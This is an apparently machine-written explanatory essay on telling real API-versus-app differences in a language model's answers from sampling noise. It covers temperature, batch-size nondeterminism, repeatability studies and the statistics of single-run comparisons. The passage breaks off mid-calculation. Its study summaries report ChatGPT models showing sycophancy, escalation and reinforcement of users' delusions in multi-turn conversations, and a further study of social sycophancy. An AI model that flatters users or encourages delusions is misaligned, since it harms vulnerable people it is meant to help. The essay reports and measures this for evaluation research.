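# Telling channel differences from run-to-run noise when one AI model is compared through its API and its consumer app

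## The two channels and why answers vary within each

People use large language models through two main channels. Developers send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), while the general public types into a consumer app on the web or on a phone, such as ChatGPT. Providers often use the same model name for both. Evaluators, who test models for accuracy, bias or safety, have good reason to prefer the API because a script can send thousands of prompts through it. Readers may then assume that the results also hold for the app. Testing that assumption requires comparing the two channels, which is difficult because repeating a prompt in either one may produce a different answer.

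Suppose an evaluator asks the app how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and it refuses. She sends the same words through the API to the model of the same name and gets step-by-step instructions. The app may be stricter, but chance alone could also produce this difference. If the model refuses this prompt in about a quarter of attempts through either channel, she could repeat the test an hour later and get the refusal from the API and the instructions from the app.

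The app and the API can be expected to produce real differences for ordinary reasons. In the app, the provider usually puts a system prompt (a set of instructions) before the user's message. The app may also route a request to one of several models that share a label, use memories of earlier conversations, give the model tools such as web search, filter the prompt or the answer, and reformat the text for display. Through the API, the developer makes many of these choices, including whether to write a system prompt, which model to use (sometimes a fixed, dated snapshot), and which tools to turn on. The provider may still filter and route API requests. Finding the cause of a given difference is a separate problem, which arises only once the evaluator knows that the difference is real.

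A *run* is one submission of one prompt on one channel in a fresh session, together with its answer. The *outcome* is what the evaluator scores in that answer, such as its correctness, whether it is a refusal, its rating, or the sources it cites. *Within-system variation* means differences between runs of the same prompt on the same channel under the same visible settings. The provider can also change things that the evaluator cannot see. The *noise floor* is the measured size of within-system variation, and the evaluator compares any difference between channels against it.

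The *channel effect* is the difference between the two channels' distributions of outcomes, meaning how often each outcome occurs over many runs of the same prompts. If the app and the API both refuse the filing-cabinet question in 25% of runs, there is no channel effect. If the rates are 60% and 25%, the effect is 35 percentage points. Individual pairs of answers will often disagree in the first case and often agree in the second.

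### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That token joins the text so far, and the model computes new scores for the next position. With $y_i$ for the score of token $i$, $N$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ for a setting that engineers call the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

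$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens could begin the answer to the filing-cabinet question, one that leads into the instructions, with a score of 2, and one that leads into a refusal, with a score of 1. The probability of drawing the refusal token is 0.27 at $T = 1$, 0.12 at $T = 0.5$, and about 1 in 22,000 at $T = 0.1$. The scores stay the same, but lowering the temperature makes the less likely token rarer. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the first draw can determine whether the whole answer is a refusal.

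At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it involves no randomness.

According to *Entry-level guide to the use of large language models for medical research* (2024), users can usually set the temperature through an API but usually not in a web app. Some models no longer allow this even through the API. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let the user set the temperature. Someone evaluating the app should therefore expect ordinary sampling noise at a temperature they don't choose or know.

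### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

OpenAI's developer help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* (undated) recommends temperature 0 for repeatable results. For users who still see differences between the API and the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for trying out models, it lists the common causes: prompts that differ by as little as a space, mismatched parameters, and different defaults and formatting. These are worth checking, but they are all on the user's side, and the list omits causes in the systems that run the model.

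The best-known account of that machinery is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the company's series of research posts. It starts from the fact that computers round numbers to a limited count of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In an extreme case from a forum summary of the post, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model's token scores are the result of a very large number of such additions.

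According to He and colleagues, the main cause of this variation is the changing number of requests a server handles at once. To use its processors efficiently, a server groups several users' requests into a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits its long sums into blocks, and therefore the order in which it adds them up. A different order means different rounding, and slightly different scores for the same prompt. Willison (2025) quotes the central claim, that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". An evaluator who sends the same prompt twice does not control which other requests are on the server, so the calculation looks random to her, although someone who knew the whole batch could predict it. Many engineers used to blame the graphics processors (GPUs), on which thousands of parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. He and colleagues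 accept that this happens but argue that it matters less than batch size.

A discrepancy in the last digits usually changes nothing, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which rounding error swaps the first- and second-ranked tokens at the point where two runs diverge. Greedy decoding then picks a different token in each run, and the rest of each answer continues from that token.

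As a remedy, He and colleagues propose batch-invariant routines, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of these routines in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The SGLang team ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through 50 trials per test under changing batch conditions. In normal mode, a test produced anywhere from 1 to 18 distinct outputs, depending on the prompt and on the software used for one part of the computation. With batch-invariant routines, every test produced exactly one. This is good evidence that batch conditions cause the variation, at least for a small model on one machine. The routines slowed the system by about 34% on average, which is presumably why a commercial provider would hesitate to use them.

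Hardware also makes answers vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources* compared greedy decoding across 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), under a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9% and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs of models that write out long chains of reasoning diverged on practically every problem within about the first hundred tokens. A 32-bit format greatly reduced the variation, but users of a hosted model don't choose the format or the GPU.

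Some APIs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws, so that even runs above temperature zero should repeat. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the effect as "(mostly) consistent output" and warns that providers also change their systems silently over time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a very small check at temperature 1.0, using byte-identical requests with the same seed. A hosted model reproduced the answer in 0 of 4 comparisons, while a server under the experimenters' control did so in 34 of 34 calls. The experimenters could not rule out that the hosted service had ignored the seed.

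### Routing and live search

So far we have assumed that the model and its input stay the same from run to run, but either can change. If a provider routes requests under one label to different models or reasoning settings, two runs can sample from different distributions, and their answers can vary much more than rounding could cause. Routing between data centres with different hardware would have a milder effect, like that of the 12 configurations above. The studies of repeatability below do not isolate either effect, so it is hard to say how much each adds in practice.

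Live search can change the model's input between runs, because the same query can return different web pages a minute later. Rover and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, name this as a likely contributor to the very low repeatability of Perplexity's Sonar, a model with built-in search. Changing search results also make the cited sources vary from run to run, so an evaluator who scores citations needs a noise floor specific to them.

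### How large the variation is

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B) on eight multiple-choice tasks, from European history to college mathematics. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and ran each task ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. A later workshop version, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, gives the same headline figures.

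The abstract also reports a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance. The best-case score counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst-case score only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics these scores were 75% and 3%, though no single run necessarily had either score. The gap means that 72 of the 100 questions were right in some runs and wrong in others. Many of these flips cancel in the total score, so accuracy can move by 15 points or less while most of the individual questions are unstable. An evaluator who looks at single prompts, as in the filing-cabinet example, faces the larger instability of individual answers.

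Atil and colleagues also found that longer answers were less stable than shorter ones, as one would expect if every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was fully repeatable, whereas the hosted copy gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions (with worked examples in the prompt). This difference suggests that the serving system caused the variation. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current ones.

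*Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a 2026 preprint by Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, reports 4,104 experiments with eight models and five API providers. The models summarised scientific abstracts or extracted fields from them, typically five times per abstract, at temperature 0. Models called through an API reproduced their own text 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on local machines.

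The headline exact-match figures, including "22.1% of the time", are probably shares of matching pairs of runs. On that reading, two API runs of the same prompt produced identical text 22.1% of the time. The supplement instead defines the exact-match rate as the share of abstracts for which all five repetitions are identical, but it also reports a rate of 0.644 for single abstracts, which under that definition could only score 0 or 1. Counting matching pairs can produce 0.644. If ten runs split into eight copies of one text and two of another, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, which is a rate of 0.644.

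The average also covers a very wide range of scores. DeepSeek Chat reached 0.800 on field extraction, while Perplexity Sonar stayed between 0.010 and 0.100. Although the abstract refers to fixed seeds, the API requests to Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity did not include one. DeepSeek still scored best among the APIs, so a missing seed can hardly be the main explanation. The records for GPT-4 are inconsistent, because they include a fixed-seed result for extraction (0.443) but the supplement's overview of experiments lists no such runs.

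More seriously, the local models were all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the API models were different models, so the comparison mixes the effect of hosting with the effect of the model. Rover and colleagues noticed this and also ran one of their local models, LLaMA 3 8B, through a cloud provider. From that test they conclude that the variation comes from the complexity of the production infrastructure, not from cloud hosting itself. The fourfold gap they found is best treated as specific to those deployments.

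Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, has the same problem in a smaller design: gpt-4o-mini through the API against llama3.1-8b on a local machine, at temperatures 0 and 0.7, with 20 or 30 runs per prompt. Her main measure is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. For exact repeats:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
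| gpt-4o-mini (API) | 0.240 | 0.987 |
| llama3.1-8b (local) | 0.093 | 0.987 |

The jump between the columns is the most useful result. At an ordinary sampling temperature, nearly every run was worded differently on both deployments, and the gap between the API and the local machine disappeared. Small changes to the prompt's wording also raised the figure for gpt-4o-mini from 0.240 to 0.572 at temperature 0.

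Nicholson's score of 0.240 does not mean that the model produces different outputs about a quarter of the time, as she claims. Thirty identical answers would score 1/30. Thirty answers split evenly between two texts would score only 2/30, or 0.07, even though two runs picked at random would differ about half the time. She also excluded refusals from the data, so the study cannot show whether refusals repeat.

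None of the three studies tested a consumer app. They show that within-system variation can be large even under the most favourable API settings, but its size in any app has to be measured in that app.

### Identical text and identical outcome

Most of the alarming numbers above concern wording. Evaluators rarely care about wording. Atil and colleagues kept the two apart by computing, for each task, the share of questions on which all ten runs gave the same text and the share on which all ten gave the same answer option. For GPT-4o, with worked examples in the prompt, the results include these:

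| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

On the second task, the model never produced the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same option every time for 95% of the questions. On college mathematics, the text was just as unstable, and the answers changed for half of the questions. An evaluator can therefore infer very little about how often the answer repeats from how often the wording does.

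Other work also finds that individual outputs can vary while their meaning or the overall success rate stays nearly the same. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that 1% to 7% of outputs differed as text under greedy decoding, but a second language model, used as a judge, rated more than 99% of them equivalent. *Validating Formal Specifications* used GPT-5 to write test cases for 43 requirements three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

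Rover and colleagues likewise stress that their non-matching texts had nearly the same meaning, scoring above 0.97 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. That is reassuring for a summary, but less so where one word decides the outcome. Adding "not" to a paragraph can reverse its advice while leaving most of the text unchanged, so measuring general similarity doesn't replace scoring the outcome itself.

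If twenty API runs of a prompt produce twenty different texts, an app answer that differs from all of them is expected and is not evidence of a channel effect. But if all twenty runs contain instructions for the filing cabinet and the app refuses, variation within the API does not readily explain the refusal, though the evaluator still has to learn how often the app refuses.

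## What comparing single runs can and cannot show

Take the filing-cabinet question again, and suppose that the model refuses it with the same probability $p$ on both channels. An evaluator who submits it once on each can get a mismatch in two ways. Either the app refuses and the API answers, which happens with probability $p(1-p)$, or the API refuses and the app answers, which has the same probability. Together these give

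$$P(\text{mismatch}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If two channels behave identically and each refuses a prompt 25% of the time, single runs from them have a 37.5% chance of disagreeing. That chance is 18% for a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time, 42% for one that occurs 30% of the time, and peaks at 50% for one that occurs half the time.

A real channel effect raises the chance that two single runs differ by only a little. If the app refuses in 60% of runs and the API in 25%, one run from each will differ with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. Two runs from the app alone would differ with probability 0.48. One mismatch therefore barely helps the evaluator tell a 35-point effect from no effect.

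If an outcome can take more than two values, the chance that two runs differ is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of each value. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 cases of full compliance. At those rates, two runs would get different labels 60% of the time.

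### Twenty prompts instead of one

Testing more prompts does not by itself separate channel differences from run-to-run noise. With 20 prompts and $p = 0.3$ for each, the evaluator should expect 20 × 0.42 = 8.4 mismatches even if the two channels are identical, so disagreement on eight of the 20 is not evidence that the app and the API differ.

The totals are also noisy. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of refusals in the app and the API. A gap of 20 percentage points means a difference of four prompts, for example 8 refusals against 4. Adding up the binomial probabilities of every pair of totals at least that far apart gives

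$$P(|X-Y| \ge 4) = \sum_{|x-y|\ge 4} \binom{20}{x}\binom{20}{y}\, 0.3^{\,x+y}\, 0.7^{\,40-x-y} \approx 0.23$$

So nearly a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of 20 points or more with no channel effect.

This calculation gives every prompt the same refusal probability, which is close to the worst case. If the model always refused six of the prompts and never refused the other 14, the average would still be 30%, but there would be no mismatches. Real prompt sets fall between these extremes. In Larsen's tests, 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label in 20 runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, models the spread of probabilities across prompts with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, and finds that it fits the results of many accuracy tests well. Under that model, the average mismatch rate is $p(1-p)$,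 half the figure above. At an average of 30%, the evaluator should expect about four mismatches in 20 prompts, and a gap of 20 points or more would occur by chance in about 8% of comparisons.

Wang's data cover only correct and incorrect answers, so refusals may follow a different curve. The evaluator would need to know how the chance of refusal varies across her own prompts, and she cannot learn that from one run of each.

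### What one run per prompt can estimate

With enough prompts, single runs do give a fair estimate of the average gap between the channels, because noise that favours the app on one prompt favours the API on another. The estimate depends on how the mismatches split. Suppose that on 84 of 200 prompts, one channel refuses and the other doesn't. If 42 go each way, the estimated gap is zero. If only the app refuses on 60 of them and only the API on 24, the gap is 18 points. If each mismatch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. With 20 prompts and eight mismatches that split 6 to 2, the gap is 20 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. This is called the sign test, and Wang shows that it agrees closely with the usual way of calculating the uncertainty of an average gap, which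 a later section covers.

Single runs cannot measure the noise floor, however many prompts are tested. Suppose every run has a 30% chance of refusal, whatever the prompt or channel. Now suppose instead that the app alone always refuses 21% of the prompts, the API alone always refuses another 21%, both always refuse 9%, and neither ever refuses the remaining 49%. With one run per prompt on each channel, both cases give the same results on average: the channels disagree on 42% of prompts and have equal refusal rates. But the channel has no effect in the first case, while in the second it fully determines whether the model refuses on 42% of prompts. Running each prompt a second time on the same channel would distinguish the two cases, because the repeats would often disagree in the first and always agree in the second.

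Wang's measurements show this ambiguity in practice. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise at temperature 0.8 came from models giving different answers to the same question, while at temperature 0.2 most of it came from differences between the questions. The total noise was about the same at both settings, and one answer per question is only enough to measure the total.

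For the same reason, a list of "prompts on which the channels differ" means little if it rests on single runs. Wang similarly notes that when answers vary a lot between runs, one cannot reliably attribute the noise to particular questions. Larsen reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, a single label at temperature 1.0 agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% under greedy decoding. So at temperature 1.0, about one label in ten misdescribes the model's usual behaviour even within a single channel.

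### Striking pairs and selective re-runs

An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports only the most striking pair is more likely to present noise as a channel difference. Suppose a model gives an embarrassing answer in 5% of runs on each channel. With one run per channel, a given prompt produces a mismatch 9.5% of the time, but a set of 20 such prompts produces at least one mismatch 86% of the time. A reader who sees only the reported pair cannot tell it from a real channel effect. The reader also needs to know how many prompts the evaluator tried and how the rest came out.

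Re-running only the mismatched prompts can also mislead. Suppose the channels are identical, again with $p = 0.3$, and the evaluator repeats both runs for every mismatched prompt. If she counts a difference as confirmed when it recurs in the same direction, she will on average confirm a false difference on 0.42 × 0.21, or about 9%, of all prompts, which is nearly two in a set of 20. If she instead re-runs only the API and drops the mismatch whenever the new answer agrees with the app, she will on average drop half of the mismatches. Neither procedure rechecks prompts that agreed the first time. With refusal rates of 60% and 25%, first runs agree 45% of the time, so she would miss almost half of the prompts with a real difference that large.

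An early press report comparing the two channels has several of these weaknesses. For *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* (Proof News, April 2024), the journalist Aaron Gordon asked Anthropic's Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that it had no definitive view and referred to "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". The consumer chatbot at claude.ai firmly rejected the idea. Gordon saw a similar difference on two more questions, one about cold weather and one about electric cars.

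The article presents one answer per channel for the climate question and mentions no repeats. If both channels hedged in 30% of runs, the API would hedge and the app would not in 21% of single-run comparisons. Three disparities in the same direction are somewhat better evidence, but three chance mismatches would all point the same way one time in four, and Gordon tried "some common myths" without saying how many. His result may well have been real, since a model that hedges on this question could do so nearly every time, but readers can't check that from the article.

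Gordon nevertheless attributed the difference in the climate answers to the additional safeguards that companies put on their branded chatbots. Proof News had some basis for this, because Anthropic and Meta had earlier told it that election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. But those statements were about elections and cannot show that the climate answers differed reliably. A second test, which asked whether a journalist should accept a bribe, has the same problem. The API at first declined to advise. After Anthropic updated the API, Gordon asked again, and the model recommended against the bribe. The update may have changed the answer, but so may run-to-run variation.

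### When one run is a long conversation

Some behaviours appear only over many turns, so the evaluator has to hold whole conversations on each channel. In a 20-turn conversation, each of the 20 scored answers depends on what came before, so the evaluator cannot count them as 20 independent observations. For example, an over-enthusiastic reply at turn 3 shapes the user's next message, which the model then responds to.

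Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of turns by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of turns per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. With 20 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 280 turns from 14 conversations carry about as much information as 27 independent answers. Treating all 280 turns as independent would make the reported uncertainty about three times too small.

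In the most detailed comparison of this kind, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how far ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking, and whether the API and the app give the same results. They took 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, on themes such as mania, vaccine conspiracies and secret weather control. A second language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and suggestible user for 20 turns. They ran each prompt once with each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and channel, for a total of 56 conversations. For the API, they used two endpoints that OpenAI says are meant to give access to the models behind ChatGPT. For the app, research assistants pasted the messages in by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next.

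Two research assistants scored each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, de-escalating, redirecting and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the mean total per turn, with the standard error in brackets. A standard error is how much a mean would typically change if the study were repeated with 14 new conversations. The last column shows the gap between the channels divided by the standard error of that gap, assuming the two sets of conversations are independent.

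| Model and behaviours | API | App | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, negative | 12.70 (1.48) | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o, positive | 0.29 (0.07) | 2.39 (0.72) | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, negative | 1.95 (0.65) | 2.26 (0.42) | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, positive | 5.05 (0.80) | 3.22 (0.66) | 1.8 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, and by the usual threshold of about two standard errors, the results are good evidence of an average difference. Kirgis and colleagues also report an "inverted trend" for GPT-5, with the app doing slightly worse than the API. The table does not support that as a finding, because the gap in negative behaviours is well within the noise and the gap in positive behaviours falls short of the threshold. The conclusion that API testing misrepresents the app therefore depends on the GPT-4o results.

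Kirgis and colleagues correctly calculated their standard errors across conversations rather than turns. The standard errors therefore already include variation between runs, mixed with variation between opening prompts. The average gap for GPT-4o can be credible without a separate estimate of run-to-run noise, but claims about particular prompts need one. In the app, GPT-4o showed more negative than positive behaviour in all five conspiracy conversations but in only two of the five on mania and psychosis. With one conversation per prompt, a contrast at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

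Similar care is needed with the paper's finding that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. Kirgis and colleagues present this as the largest difference across all the behaviours, and picking out the largest of many differences may favour one inflated by noise. The means are 0.81 and 0.02, and almost any gap produces a large ratio when the smaller mean is so close to zero. The gap is about 2.1 standard errors, which is borderline for 14 conversations.

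The averages would also have been different after 10 turns or after 40, because the gap in GPT-4o's behaviour was widest in the early turns and had closed after about turn 15. One research assistant described an app conversation in which GPT-4o first recommended professional help, then switched after about turn 7 and escalated rapidly. Treating the 13 or so turns that followed as separate confirmations would have counted that one switch many times.

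Scoring also adds noise. The correlation between the two assistants' scores was only 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. It ranged from 0.68 for referrals to help down to 0.09 for harmful advice. GPT-5 also graded every reply, and its scores agreed somewhat better with each assistant's than the assistants' scores did with each other. Random disagreement between graders widens the standard errors and makes a real gap harder to see, so it cannot explain the GPT-4o result. The assistants who pasted messages into the app and scored the replies as they arrived knew which channel they were scoring, which could have biased their scores in one direction. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results held whichever grader they used, which makes such a bias less likely.

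### A reversal after two months

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's results for the same 14 prompts in mid-August, using GPT-5 as the grader for both. The GPT-4o endpoint scored about the same on both dates. The GPT-5 endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but far more positive than negative in October. Kirgis and colleagues call this a complete reversal and take it as a sign of how much a model can change while its name stays the same.

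Even without same-day repeats, ordinary variation between conversations is an unlikely explanation for the difference between August and October. It would have had to push most of 14 separate conversations towards negative behaviour in August and most of another 14 the other way in October. The steady GPT-4o scores also count against a general change in the grader or the testing software.

Same-day repeats would test whether the conversations in one batch are separate draws. If the provider routed all requests to a particular version of the model for a day, or if some setting differed between the August and October tests of GPT-5, all 14 conversations in a batch would have shifted together. For that kind of variation, the study has one observation per date, not 14. Two batches on the same day and another a few days later would have shown how much the endpoint's average moves when nobody has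 announced a change. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the two batches differed by more than chance variation between individual conversations. It does not show whether the endpoint changed once, varies from week to week, or was tested slightly differently each time. A lasting change would not be surprising, since OpenAI describes this endpoint as pointing to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

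### Fifteen users and seven models

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires, in Russian, to 22 models through their APIs. They also compared API and app answers for what they call "the same seven models". The models scored lower on hostility and aggression through the API than through the app, which they found noteworthy because one might expect stronger safety restrictions in the app.

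Through the API, each model completed each questionnaire three times at each available temperature setting, for a total of six or nine runs. The app data come from 15 volunteers, who each chose a model they already used and submitted each questionnaire once, in a new chat on their own account. With 15 volunteers spread over seven models, at least three models had only one or two app runs per questionnaire. No volunteer submitted a questionnaire twice, so the app data provide no estimate of run-to-run noise. The apps also had memory functions, so two volunteers using the same model could get different scores because of their earlier chats, chance, or both.

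The repeated API runs provide a noise floor for that channel, which weakens the main finding. Fedorinina and colleagues list the aggression and hostility indices among the scales that varied most between API runs. The reported difference between the channels is largest on these scales, where a single app answer is least informative.

The inputs also differed, so more runs would not have fixed the comparison. Through the API, the models were asked for the first answer that came to mind, while in the app they were asked for an accurate answer that matched their state. Two of the seven app models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, are not on the list of models tested through the API, so at most five could have been the same. The hostility result could come from the wording, the models, the users' histories, the channel or chance.

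The same study contains an example of an inflated count. Fedorinina and colleagues tested whether models take on the traits of their users by correlating the volunteers' own scores with those of their apps. They report a correlation of 0.63 with a p-value of about $10^{-67}$. The p-value is valid only if the 600 pairs of scores are independent, but they come from 15 people with 40 scales each, and many of the scales measure closely related traits. The true uncertainty is therefore far larger than the p-value suggests.

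## Collecting runs so that only the channel differs

Repeated runs average out random variation, but a difference the evaluator introduces, like the changed wording in the questionnaire study, shifts every run on one channel in the same direction. She has to remove any such difference before collecting runs.

She should leave the app's system prompt, filters, routing and sampling settings in place, because they are part of the channel and people who use the app cannot opt out of them. She should match what a user or developer can choose, such as the model and the tools, and keep the timing and scoring of the test the same. The table lists the steps in order.

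| Step | False difference it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Match the app's model label to an API identifier, and record that the match is unverified | Two different models compared under one name |
| 2. Align reasoning effort and tools | A model that reasons longer or searches the web on one channel only |
| 3. Turn off memory and personalisation | Answers shaped by the account's earlier chats |
| 4. Open a fresh session for every run | Answers shaped by the previous prompt |
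| 5. Rotate accounts | One account's peculiarity mistaken for the app's behaviour |
| 6. Submit on both channels at the same time, in mixed order | A model update that falls between two collection periods |
| 7. Log failures and refusals separately | Refusals that disappear from one channel's average |
| 8. Reduce both outputs to plain text and score them blind with one pipeline | Scores that depend on formatting or on the grader's expectations |

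Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent 1,458 prompts from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times on each channel. Across the resulting answers, about 102,000 in total, the API was slightly more accurate on average.

### Matching the model and its settings

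Providers rarely disclose the exact model version their app uses. Wang and colleagues used the providers' documentation, the names shown in the app and public release information to choose the closest API identifier. They paired ChatGPT's "GPT 5.3 Instant" with `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, and "GPT 5.4 Thinking" with the snapshot `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`. An identifier that ends in "latest" can switch to a new version mid-study. A dated snapshot avoids this, but it stops matching the app if the provider updates the app. Wang and colleagues therefore call their matches approximate. Kirgis and colleagues also had to assume that their matches were right.

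The app's default model can change too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested whether four chatbots side too readily with users who describe a personal conflict. Klem and Peters collected their first set of app answers from 30 April to 4 May 2026 and began the second on 7 May. On 5 May, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. Klem and Peters noticed the change and had their software select GPT-5.3. Otherwise the second set would have compared GPT-5.5 in the app with GPT-5.3 through the API. The evaluator should therefore select the model for every run, as Wang and colleagues' software did, and save the label that the app displays.

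On the API side, an intermediary can introduce another difference. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim from 0 to 100. They first used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but dropped it when the ratings it returned differed by up to 10 points from those returned by the providers' own APIs. They give no further details, so chance may explain some of the discrepancy. Kirgis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, so their API results could include an effect of the intermediary.

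Reasoning effort is how much working a model writes out before it answers. Apps often present it as a choice between a "fast" and a "thinking" mode. Wang and colleagues matched Gemini's fast mode with the API's low setting and its thinking mode with the high setting. Klem and Peters also matched the fast mode with the low setting, but outsiders cannot confirm that the two are equivalent. In Scarso and colleagues' tests of February 2026, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave the pseudo-scientific claim an average of 75.0 through the API without reasoning and 48.8 with it. An evaluator who compared one variant in the app with the other through the API could wrongly attribute a 26-point gap to the channel when it came from the difference in reasoning.

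Wang and colleagues switched off all tools for ChatGPT and Claude. They could not switch off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt on both channels with the line "Please do not use web search." This kept the inputs identical, but Gemini may still have searched, so their statement that tools cannot have contributed to the gap is too strong for Gemini. An evaluator who cannot switch off search can save the app's citations and search notices and count how often the model searched anyway.

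Temperature cannot be matched across the two channels because the app does not show it. Using the API's default at least reproduces what an ordinary developer gets, and Klem and Peters did this for their main comparison. Scarso and colleagues set it to 0, so their API ratings probably vary less than they would at the default. The spread of those ratings would then underestimate the default API's run-to-run noise.

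### Sessions and accounts

Wang and colleagues opened new accounts and turned off chat history and memory. Each trial, meaning one pass through a set of prompts, began in a new browser profile without cookies or other stored data. The software opened a new chat for each prompt.

The main text and one appendix say this, but another appendix contradicts them. It says that Wang and colleagues sent all 200 questions in one session in the main app runs of BBQ, a test of social bias, so that "later items arrive with conversation history". They also reran BBQ with each question in a fresh request, but on only two of the seven systems. Claude Haiku's accuracy was 83.1%, against 84.0% in the main runs, and ChatGPT Instant's was 93.7%, against 93.9%. If history did carry over in the main runs, it made little difference for those two.

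A provider may also treat accounts differently, for example by testing a new feature on only some of them. Wang and colleagues used five ChatGPT accounts, three Claude accounts and three Gemini accounts, and rotated the five trials among them. Accounts with the same provider had the same subscription, and all requests came from the same network.

The study ran BBQ three times from each of three accounts per provider to see whether the account affected the score. The Claude accounts scored within about a point of each other, as did the Gemini accounts. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

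That test treated the answers as independent, although all three accounts had answered the same 200 questions, so it overstated the noise. In the main experiment, two app runs of the same BBQ question on this system got the same score 94.5% of the time. This figure is the *test-retest agreement*. It implies an average variance of (1 − 0.945)/2 = 0.0275 per run, and with 600 runs per account, the standard error of the difference between two accounts is

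$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.0275}{600}} \approx 0.0096$$

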